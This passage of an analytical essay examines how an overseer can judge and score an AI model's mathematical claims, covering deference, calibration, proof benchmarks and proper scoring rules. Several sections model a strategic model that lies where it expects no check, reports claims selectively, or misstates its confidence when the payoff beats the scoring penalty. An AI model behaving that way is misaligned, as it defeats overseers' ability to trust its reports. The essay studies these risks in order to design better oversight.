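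The other assumptions then become doubtful too. The model's initial credences come from its training, and there is no reason why the overseer should share them. The model may not have reached 0.9 by anything like Bayes' rule. An overseer who hasn't noticed that two of the possibilities exclude each other can't add up their probabilities correctly, so the step from each possibility to the whole group also fails. Learning more truths doesn't always bring a reasoner closer to the truth, either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the prior of a reasoner without logical omniscience contains no correct hypothesis, and that it behaves pathologically as the reasoner conditions on more mathematical truths.

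One's own future self is an easier case, because it uses the same methods with more time. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact "at least x" rule "false and undesirable" for logical inductors, because some sentences refer to their own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its price tomorrow is below 50 cents, learning that the price will be 70 cents should make you certain that the sentence is false.

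An overseer who can't rely on shared methods can use the model's track record instead. If a model is known to be calibrated, 90% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are true, and Roussos argues that we can apply this frequency to the next such claim. Roussos would often defer even to an expert who is not perfectly calibrated, if we don't know which way the expert errs and have no better evidence. This argument doesn't require a shared starting point, but the next claim has to resemble the earlier ones.

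### When the reports are awkward

Suppose a model assigns a credence of 0.9 to a theorem and 0.4 to an obvious restatement of it. An overseer who adopted both credences would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the theorem is true, and would sell the same kind of ticket on the restatement for 40 cents. Because the two tickets always pay the same amount, the overseer would be certain to lose 50 cents.

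Elga's rule for gurus seems to help here, because the overseer has information the model apparently lacks: the two statements are equivalent. If the model treats them as independent, its credence that both are true is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and its credence that both are false is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Given that they are equivalent, its credence in the theorem should be 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. Other assumptions about how the model's credences in the two statements are related give answers from 0.8 to 1.

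But that calculation assumes the model's judgment is sound, and the mismatch is a reason to doubt it. The model may have recognized a famous theorem in one wording and guessed in the other. The overseer would do better to tell the model that the two versions are equivalent and ask for its reasons. A proof of either version would prove both, but if the 0.9 came only from the familiar wording, the overseer should give it little weight. The overseer should also trust the model's other credences less, since rephrasing those questions might have produced very different numbers.

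When two strong models disagree, the overseer can't defer to both. If one gives a theorem 0.9 and the other 0.2, Gaifman's rule gives two answers, and Roussos concludes that no theory of this type can resolve such disagreements. Elga argues that people who consider each other equally good judges should give each other's opinions equal weight. Suppose you and a friend disagree about who won each of many horse races, and each time you are 70% confident that you were right just because the opinion is yours. You could then conclude that you were the better judge without ever having checked a result. An overseer who habitually sided with its own institution's model would likewise come to credit that model with a better track record without having checked its claims.

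An overseer can give two models equal weight without averaging their credences. Suppose one model reports 0.9 and the other 0.2, which average to 0.55. If the overseer started at 0.5 and the models had independent evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply their odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, giving 9 to 4, or a credence of about 0.69. If both models had read the same flawed paper, their opinions would count for much less than two independent ones. Two reports of 0.9 justify a credence of about 0.99 if the models' evidence is independent, but only 0.9 if it is the same.

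On the right-reasons view, a rival to Elga's position, whoever has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion. This is attractive in mathematics, because a model with a valid proof has no reason to compromise. But an overseer who can't tell which model has the valid proof can't use the rule.

A model that is usually right can also mislead by choosing which claims to report. Suppose it gives credence 0.95 to each of a thousand claims, and 950 are true. It reports only the most surprising ones, which include a tenth of the true claims and four-fifths of the false ones. The overseer then receives 95 true claims and 40 false ones, so only about 70% are true, even though the model is calibrated on the full thousand and stated its credences honestly. The overseer should therefore condition on both the model's credence and the fact that the model chose to report the claim.

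Finally, a model may report a check that it did not perform. Gaifman's rule is about an expert's credence, but the overseer sees only a report. Suppose the model reports that it searched a million cases for a counterexample. The overseer might have credence 0.95 in the claim if the search took place and 0.6 if it did not. If the overseer is 90% sure that the search took place, its credence in the claim should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.92.

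Unlike the theorem, the search is an event that leaves traces, so the overseer can check the computer's logs, which usually takes much less work than checking the mathematics. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that justified reliance requires this kind of inspection. Users must be able to see whether the evidence a system cites supports its claim. Average accuracy isn't enough, they argue, because a source can be reliable overall and still miss its own limits in a particular case.

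### Honest error and error that serves an aim

A model makes an honest error when it tries to answer correctly and fails. Such errors depend on things like the length of a proof or the obscurity of the subject, not on what the overseer will do with the answer. If the overseer checks a random sample of the model's claims and finds that 2% are wrong, it can expect about 2% of similar unchecked claims to be wrong.

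If a model makes errors to serve an aim, where it makes them depends on their consequences. A model that aimed to get an overseer to adopt a certain design, for example, would have a reason to give a false proof that the design was safe. It would also have a reason to be accurate about everything else, especially where it expected someone to check. The overseer could then learn very little about the safety proof from the model's record on checked claims.

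Suppose an overseer has credence 0.99 that a model is honest but wrong on 2% of claims, and credence 0.01 that it is strategic, meaning that it is always right when it expects a check and otherwise lies when lying would benefit it. The overseer checks a hundred claims, and all are correct. An honest model would get all hundred right only about 13% of the time, but a strategic model that expected the checks would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the credence that the model is strategic rises from 0.01 to about 0.07.

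The overseer should also have considered that the model might be honest and almost never wrong. The clean record would support that hypothesis just as much as the strategic one, so if it started out much more likely, it would remain so by the same ratio. More checks of this kind can't change the ratio, because the model would be expected to pass them all under either hypothesis, but checks that the model can't foresee could change it.

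The usual checks for honest error also work less well on a strategic model. Asking a confused model the same question in different words may produce inconsistent answers, but a strategic model could keep its answers consistent. Asking a copy of the model for a second opinion doesn't help if the copy has the same aim.

In Dorst and colleagues' theory of Total Trust, the expert supplies only the credences, and the decision maximizes the expected payoff to the person who defers. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. But an overseer who lets a model make the decision also needs the model to maximize the right payoffs. Total Trust does not cover this case, because the model's credences, however good, don't guarantee that it will.

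### Questions an accurate model cannot answer

Even a perfectly honest model that never made a mistake would leave some questions to others. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a false answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
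- **Human-level:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. In the simplest version, the system A involves no randomness and always answers in finite time. A program G queries A about whether G always stops. G then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

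G runs forever if A answers that G stops, and it stops otherwise. That answer would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A itself can never give that answer, so A is not human-level. A longer proof covers systems that use randomness or may run forever.

The theorem depends heavily on the definition of trust. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, so it proves nothing if A is not. An overseer who is 99% sure that A is accurate has good reason to believe that G stops, but has not proved it. The definition of human-level is also very demanding, because a single failure violates it. Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that humans have mathematical insights no machine could have, and critics replied that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid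 that dispute by claiming only that a solution exists for people who assume the system is accurate.

Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but about which the system always answers "don't know". Extending the system to handle that program produces a new system that fails in the same way on another program.

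An overseer should therefore not defer to the model on questions that depend on the model's own answers, much like the exception for logical inductors. This exception hardly matters for a theorem about primes or exotic spheres, but it could matter for software. A similar theorem covers systems that judge whether programs ever do something harmful, and some of those programs may call the system that is judging them. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

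### Knowledge or an appeal to authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether an overseer who defers to a computer about a true theorem knows the theorem in the way a mathematician does. The debate began with the four color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1977 by having a computer spend more than a month checking 1,834 cases. Two years later, Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had turned mathematics into an experimental science, because our belief in the theorem rests on the premise that carefully written programs are reliable, which only experience can support.

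Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend a reply by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may rely on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning, but "my memory is reliable" is not a step in the proof. According to Burge, she is entitled to trust her memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason not to, and her knowledge is still a priori. Appel and Haken understood exactly how their program checked each case, so it was doing their reasoning for them, and they could trust it as the mathematician trusts her memory.

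Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is nearly always right, we have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but not a priori ones. Duede and Davey put language models in the same category, because nobody can identify the method they use to reach their answers. Duede and Davey make an exception if the model writes a formal proof and a program we understand checks every step. We can then know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and we don't know how the model found it.

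*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) qualifies that exception. People check that a formal statement matches the informal one partly by testing definitions on examples, which provides only inductive support. One early formal proof about prime numbers used a definition under which there were no primes, so it proved nothing of interest.

Burge accepts that his entitlement is defeasible, since the computer might have malfunctioned. An overseer who knows how often such malfunctions happen should allow for them in its credence, whether or not its knowledge counts as a priori. The important difference between a transparent checker and an opaque model is the burden of proof. On Burge's view, an overseer may trust the checker until it has a reason for doubt, but to trust the model it needs evidence of how often the model is right.

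In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but a mathematician who only sees that Lean accepted the proof has not been through the dialogue, so does not yet know the result is true.

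*When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) makes an argument about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that supports the opposite conclusion. A formal system is meant to separate a proof's validity from anyone's understanding of it. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check, so believing the result doesn't require trusting the model or the company that produced it. Friedman is right that most people will take someone else's word that the check succeeded. But this testimony is unusually easy to test, and an overseer with enough at stake can run the check itself.

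*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful clinical trial, but no human understands how it was found. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would gladly take it. An overseer who only has to decide whether to rely on a theorem is in a similar position to that patient. But if the overseer also has to recognize when the theorem's assumptions don't fit its problem, it will need someone who understands the mathematics.

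## Calibration: how often models are right, and whether they know it

On Burge's view, an overseer needs evidence of how often an opaque model is right before relying on it. The simplest evidence is the base rate, the share of the model's claims of a given kind that turn out correct. If four in five of its proofs have been correct, 0.8 is a sensible starting credence for the next one. The overseer can assign more accurate credences if the model also gives some sign of which proofs are wrong.

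### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model makes ten claims, seven of which are true. Two forecasters assign credences to the claims without knowing which are true. Ann gives every claim 0.7. Ben gives 0.9 to the seven true claims and 0.3 to the three false ones.

Ann is calibrated because 70% of the claims she gave 0.7 are true. Ben is not, because every claim he gave 0.9 is true and every claim he gave 0.3 is false. Calibration error is the average gap between each credence a forecaster uses and the share of claims at that credence that are true, weighted by the number of claims at each credence. Ann's error is 0, and Ben's is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16.

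Ann's credences are nevertheless useless for choosing among the claims. Ben is better at discrimination, which means giving true claims higher credences than false ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Ann scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben scores 1.

If relying on a claim gains $1 when it is true and loses $4 when it is false, an overseer should rely only on claims with a credence above 0.8. An overseer who follows Ann relies on no claims and gains nothing, while one who follows Ben relies on the seven true claims and gains $7. Once Ben has a long enough record, the overseer can also easily correct his miscalibration by reading his 0.9 as nearly 1 and his 0.3 as nearly 0. The overseer cannot find out which three claims are false by correcting Ann's numbers.

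Ten claims are far too few to measure calibration. Even if 70% of the claims a forecaster rates at 0.7 are true in the long run, exactly seven of the next ten will be true only about 27% of the time.

### Which claims to count

The claim in the 177-page paper on exotic spheres belongs to several classes: claims by OpenAI models, claims in topology, claims to have settled a famous problem, and claims that OpenAI chose to publish. Each class has its own base rate of correctness, and it isn't obvious which one the overseer should use. This reference-class problem also came up in judging conjectures by their resemblance to earlier ones.

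Contest problems are the easiest class to measure, but the results may not carry over to research. The people who set a contest know a solution, and they choose problems that a strong student can solve in a few hours. Nobody knows whether an open problem has a short proof, or any proof. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) note that leading models were already competitive on olympiad-style problems when the best public models failed on nearly all of First Proof's first batch, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research.

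The rate also depends on the system. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on the same ten questions. Experts judged about five of the model's solutions correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and most assessors accepted six by Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind.

Open problems also vary greatly in difficulty. Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and many of those that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) made a harder test from 68 of the 652 problems still open, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and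 the other four models solved none, which is less than one would have expected by extrapolating from the obscure problems.

The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially understate their mathematical ability. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it.

Another limitation of the 3% figure is that it measures the share of problems a model solved, whereas an overseer judging a proof needs the share of *claimed* solutions that are correct. A model that solves 3% of problems and says it couldn't solve the rest is never wrong, while one that solves 50% and writes confident false proofs for the others is wrong half the time.

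### What happened when experts checked

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how often claimed solutions are correct. They collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in at most eight pages and had never posted online. On these they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university "harnesses", programs that make many calls to public models. First Proof ran all four systems itself, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

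Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without being told which system wrote each one. At least two referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or unacceptable. A solution with a mathematical gap could be rated as needing minor revisions only if the referee trusted any specialist to fix the gap without a second review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories.

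At most 24 of the 39 solutions passed, or 62%, so 0.7 is too high a credence for a solution from one of these systems. The seven problems had at most 28 solutions, and the editors rejected at least four of those. On the first problem, for example, three systems correctly constructed the mathematical structure the question asked about, and the fourth tried to prove that it could not exist.

The choice of problems also affected the rate. Before the test, the organizers tried the problems on weaker settings of GPT-5.5 and on models from two other companies, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the ten was solved. The systems would presumably have done better on unscreened problems. But every problem had a proof of eight pages or less, which an open problem may not have. Spending mattered too, since ChatGPT's solutions cost $117 in total and those of the most expensive harness cost $4,799, so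 the success rate of one is a poor guide to that of the other.

Google DeepMind had already tried a much larger set of problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier, a language model that reads the proposed proofs, and 212 responses passed it. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these:

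| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The base rate is therefore 31.5% for the claim "this argument is valid" and 6.5% for "this settles Erdős's problem". Most of the 50 misdirected answers used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given Aletheia the site's definitions. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem and made it too easy.

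The rate is lower still for claims that a solution is new. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, which left four new ones. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched old papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because it mixes new proofs with old ones and because "open" on the website only means that nobody there knew of a solution.

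These figures describe an agent from a year ago, and base rates for models go out of date quickly. The more recent evidence is less systematic. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results by an internal version of Astra. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem.

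The assessments vary in depth, and three of the ten results had only one. One reviewer of the eighth chapter, on a conjecture about volume, asked for major revisions because its analysis was too compressed to check fully. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as incompletely verified. They also withdrew their own objection to the sixth chapter because it was to a formula that wasn't in the manuscript. Software had lost a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned the probability of a failure into the probability of a success. The assessments come from the Sienickis' own project, so they are less independent than First Proof's referee reports. Some outside work supports the results, however. For example, another mathematician has since proved a stronger theorem than the one in the seventh chapter.

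Ten results without a known error make a weak base rate even if the checking was perfect. A model that is wrong 26% of the time would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. (The ten results also came with Lean proofs, which are much better evidence for these particular theorems.)

The ten were not a random sample, either. OpenAI called them "a selection", and the programmer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a more general complaint that Terence Tao had made in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They say such announcements give the number of successes without the number of attempts.

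### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model behind its October release. There were about 4,000, and the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. So the model produced something worth releasing on about 9% of the problems. The share it solved outright is lower, because some manuscripts report only partial progress.

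The error rate of the manuscripts is harder to estimate. OpenAI withdrew three of them (0.4%) within a day. It also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Those revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. Counting all 17 manuscripts as errors gives a rate of 2.4%, though not every revision fixed a mathematical mistake.

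The withdrawals give only a lower bound on the number of manuscripts with bad arguments. OpenAI withdraws a manuscript after someone finds an error and the company fails to repair it. In one day, mathematicians could read only a small part of the release. Suppose they had carefully checked a random tenth of the manuscripts and caught every fatal error in them. Three withdrawals would then suggest about thirty bad manuscripts in the whole release, or 4%. If they had checked a hundredth, the estimate would be about 40%. Nobody knows what share they checked, so a 0.4% withdrawal rate is compatible with a wide range of error rates.

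The three withdrawals all stem from the one sign error that Retraction Watch reported, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. An estimate based on a single mistake is very uncertain, however many manuscripts the mistake affected.

A flaw in a proof may also have caused serious problems for someone who relied on the proof before it was repaired. If an overseer had built on a theorem whose statement OpenAI later corrected, it would have helped little that the manuscript stayed online. An overseer deciding how much to trust a model's claims should therefore count corrected statements as errors, but not updated citations.

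The model's 372 successes in 4,000 attempts support a credence of less than 0.1 that it will solve a new problem like the ones OpenAI chose. Someone who is impressed by the successes and overlooks the number of attempts might expect a solution.

An overseer would also like to know what the model produced when it failed, because that affects how far to trust the successes. OpenAI released nothing on about 3,600 of the problems. If the model reported that it was stuck on those, it recognized its own limits very well. If it wrote a plausible but false proof for each, something else had to filter them out. A filter that let through 1% of 3,600 false proofs would have put 36 bad results into the release, about a tenth of the total. With only 100 false proofs, the same filter would have let through one.

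A single error rate for the whole release would be of limited use, because the manuscripts with Lean proofs belong in a separate class.

### Do models know when they are right?

Early experiments were encouraging. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, and it stayed moderately well calibrated on kinds of arithmetic it had not been trained on. The same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could often estimate whether their own answers were true. Calibration is harder to measure on research proofs, because an expert has to read each one, whereas a computer could mark the short answers in these experiments by the thousand.

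First Proof asked its four systems for proofs but not probabilities. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which leaves little room for an answer such as "I think this works, but I'm only 60% sure of Lemma 4." Requesting a probability with each solution would have taken almost no extra effort, and comparing those probabilities with the referees' verdicts would have provided a small test of calibration. One system, Princeton's Momus, did describe its solution to the second problem as only partial, and the editors rejected that solution.

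When a model states no probability, readers may judge its confidence from how it writes, which can mislead them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to be meticulous about routine steps and cursory about the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. In a human author, such care over the easy steps would suggest similar care over the hard ones.

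Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined this habit more closely in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than those in the second batch. All eight proofs were wrong, and each relied on at least one important unsupported claim. When asked whether two probability measures were equivalent, the model assumed a false equivalence that gave it the wrong answer, and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

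The study then tried to detect such claims automatically. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "it is known", and a language model judged whether each flagged sentence was both important and unsupported. The model confirmed five sentences, all of them real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs misused a real theorem or formula without any such phrase. An overseer could use a search like this to decide which sentences to question, but not to conclude that a proof is sound.

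**Agreement among repeated samples** is another possible signal. The overseer asks the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. This works well when wrong answers tend to differ. For example, two runs that miscalculate a 20-digit number are unlikely to get the same wrong number, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

Comparing answers across runs works less well for yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers match, and worse still when the runs share a misconception. Runs that depend on the same belief should count as one run, just as reports from two models with the same evidence should count as one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer to the question about measures in all three runs, and the same wrong answer to a second question in both of the runs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined.

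Agreement between different systems can have the same weakness. On First Proof's first problem, the three systems that agreed were right, but all three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and two of their solutions were similar. The dissenting system used Gemini. All three passing solutions to the second problem followed the outline of one recent human paper. Matching answers are also weak evidence that each argument is valid, since a sound proof and a broken one can reach the same conclusion.

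**Internal signals** might reveal uncertainty that is missing from a model's written answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on their model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones, which is another instance of the reference-class problem. Training a similar detector for research proofs would require a large number of proofs labeled right or wrong, and First Proof needed thirty experts to grade 39.

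Aletheia's verifier is a different kind of self-check, in which one part of a system reads what another part wrote. In Feng and colleagues' figures, at least 13 of the 700 problems (1.9%) got a correct answer to the intended question, compared with about 6% of the 212 responses that passed the verifier. Passing therefore multiplied the chance of a correct answer by at most 3.3, and by less if the verifier also rejected some correct answers. That is useful for deciding what experts should read first, but far more bad answers than good ones still passed.

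### A forecast about the Riemann hypothesis

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters also did badly. A week before the announcement, they still predicted a proof around 2035.

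This was a question about events, not mathematics. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known that the hypothesis was true and had a proof, but would still have had to guess whether anyone would find the proof and announce it within 40 days. That depended on who was working on the problem, how much computing they had, and how far they had got. A person could consistently have given the hypothesis a credence of 0.98 and an imminent proof a credence of 0.0005. Claude's answer is therefore no evidence about how well it judges mathematical statements or its own proofs.

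In a later answer, Claude said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether something will be proved within 40 days if a proof may already exist.

The miss is weaker evidence about Claude's forecasts of events than it looks, because this forecast became widely known for being so wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model made 4,000 forecasts of 0.05%, about two of the events would happen, and those are the two that people would post online. Suppose an overseer ignored this selection and had a credence of 0.01 that events to which Claude assigns 0.05% really happen 10% of the time, but otherwise took its forecasts at face value. By Bayes' rule, seeing one such event happen would raise that credence to about 0.67.

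## Scoring stated credences when answers are costly to check

First Proof could have asked its four systems for a probability with each solution, but they would have had no particular reason to answer honestly. A proper scoring rule provides a reason, because a forecaster's expected reward is highest when it states its real credence. However, someone has to check the claim before paying the reward, and checking a long proof can cost more than the reward.

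### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. Count the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reward is then

1 − (outcome − report)²

A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false. A forecaster whose real credence is p and who reports q expects to earn

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

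Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs nothing exactly when q = p, so the rule is proper.

The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good introduced, assigns a credence q the score ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the credence in a false claim from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the Brier reward by only 0.02 but doubles the logarithmic loss from 4.6 to 9.2. If the credence is 1 and the claim is false, the logarithmic loss is infinite.

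Some rewards that look reasonable are not proper. If the reward is 1 minus the absolute, rather than squared, difference between outcome and report, a forecaster with credence 0.7 expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.7 from reporting 1, so it does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier reward depends on both calibration and discrimination. Ann, who gave all ten claims a credence of 0.7, would average 0.79. Ben's credences were miscalibrated but separated the true claims from the false ones, and he would average about 0.97.

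A reasoner with enough time could always earn the full reward on a mathematical claim, whereas even the best forecaster may fall short of it when predicting rain. An honest forecaster with credence p in a mathematical claim expects to lose p(1 − p) of the full reward, and could avoid that loss by settling the claim before reporting. If the full reward is $1,000, settling the claim is worth $210 to a forecaster with credence 0.7 and $47.50 to one with credence 0.95. A forecaster that pays for its own computing should stop thinking once settling the claim would cost more than that. Raising the reward therefore encourages more computation as well as strengthening the incentive to be honest.

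A low score is hard to interpret because the model may have misreported its credence, lacked the ability to do better, or stopped early when more work wasn't worth it. To compare two models, an overseer should give them the same claims and the same limit on computation.

### Paying for a sample of the claims

If a model submits a thousand claims that each cost $5,000 to check, checking them all would cost $5 million. The overseer could instead check each claim with a fixed probability of 2%, at a total cost of about $100,000, and give the Brier reward only for the claims it checks. This multiplies every expected reward by 0.02, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true credence. The incentive is 50 times weaker, but the overseer can offset this by making the reward 50 times larger. The model must not be able to predict which claims the overseer will check.

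An overseer may be tempted to save money by checking fewer of the claims the model is sure about. Say it checks half of the claims with a stated credence below 0.9 and a tenth of the rest, and fines the model (outcome − report)² for each claim it checks. A model with a real credence of 0.7 then faces these fines:

| Report | Chance of a check | Average fine if checked | Average fine overall |
|---|---|---|---|
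| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2725 | 0.027 |

The model can cut its expected penalty by about three-quarters by overstating its confidence. If the overseer instead gives a reward of 1 − (outcome − report)² for checked claims and nothing for the others, the model can gain by understating its confidence, because that makes a check more likely. With a real credence of 0.95, its average reward would be 0.095 for reporting honestly and 0.445 for reporting 0.7.

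The overseer can correct this by dividing each fine or reward by the chance of a check. If that chance is one in ten, each fine is multiplied by ten, and a model whose credence is 0.7 faces an average fine of 0.2725 for reporting 0.95, compared with 0.21 for reporting 0.7. The overseer may choose how often to check a claim by any method, as long as it knows the chance and the chance is never zero. But the payments can become very large. If the overseer checks only one confident claim in a thousand, a false claim with a stated credence of 0.99 carries a fine of 980 when checked, which won't deter anyone who couldn't pay it.

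The correction also isn't available when checks happen haphazardly. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts because of an error that had come to light, and mistakes like that are easier to confirm than their absence. Assume that false claims end up checked half the time and true ones a tenth of the time. With a real credence of 0.9, the report that earns the most is then

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

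so a model that learned from such checks would learn to sound much less sure than it was.

A scoring rule also can't guarantee honesty from a model that has something else to gain. A model that states 0.9 when its real credence is 0.2 gives up an average of 0.7², or 0.49, of the full reward. If the reward is $1,000 and the overseer checks 2% of claims, the average loss is $9.80. A strategic model that would gain more than this from having the overseer rely on a false claim does better by lying.

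### Paying for an answer without checking it

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) use the Brier rule to obtain the answer to a hard computation. Their characters are Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and works only for money, and Arthur, who can do only short calculations.

Take the formula "(x or y) and (x or z)", where each letter can be true or false. There are eight possible assignments, and five of them make the formula true: the four in which x is true, and the one in which x is false but y and z are both true. Arthur wants to know what share of the assignments make the formula true. Merlin reports a share. Arthur then flips three coins to choose an assignment, tests it, and pays Merlin 1 − (outcome − report)², where the outcome is 1 if the formula came out true. (Azar and Micali's version pays exactly twice this, which doesn't affect the incentive.)

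Merlin knows that the outcome will be 1 with probability 5/8, so the Brier rule makes 5/8 his best report:

- Reporting 5/8 earns 1 − (5/8 × 3/8), or about 0.766 on average.
- Reporting 1/2 earns (1/8)² less, or 0.75.

The share is a fixed mathematical fact, but it is also the probability that a randomly chosen case passes the test, so Arthur can apply a scoring rule to it. He never verifies the share. He relies on Merlin being able to calculate it and wanting to be paid. Azar and Micali prove that one message from Merlin is enough for any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Ordinary one-message proofs, which Arthur would have to verify, can't do as much unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

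The weakness is that the incentive to count exactly shrinks rapidly as the number of variables grows. With n variables, a count that is wrong by one changes the share by 1/2^n and lowers Merlin's average reward by only 1/4^n. For three variables, that loss is 1/64. For a hundred, it is about 6 × 10^−61, far less than a trillionth of a cent even if the prize is $100 trillion. Azar and Micali's Merlin would still do the work because his computing is free. A model that had to pay for its computing would do better to submit a rough estimate.

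Scoring works worst for claims that something holds without exception. Claiming that no assignment makes a formula true amounts to reporting that the share of assignments that do is 0. A model that had found a single counterexample among 2^100 assignments could still report 0 and lose almost nothing in its score.

A larger error, such as misreporting a share by 0.1, lowers Merlin's expected payment by 1% of the prize, or $10,000 if the prize is $1 million. But Arthur could estimate the share without Merlin by testing 2,500 random assignments, which would typically give an error of about 0.01. The method is therefore most useful when even one test takes a lot of time or money. For example, an overseer could ask a model what share of its thousand manuscripts are sound, have one randomly chosen manuscript refereed, and pay the model by the Brier rule. Without the model's report, the overseer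 might need to have a hundred manuscripts refereed to estimate the share to within about 0.05.

### Scoring without any answers

An overseer who lacks the resources to check even one claim can still compare a model's credences with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose this for tasks on which people can't judge whether a model is right. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal history.

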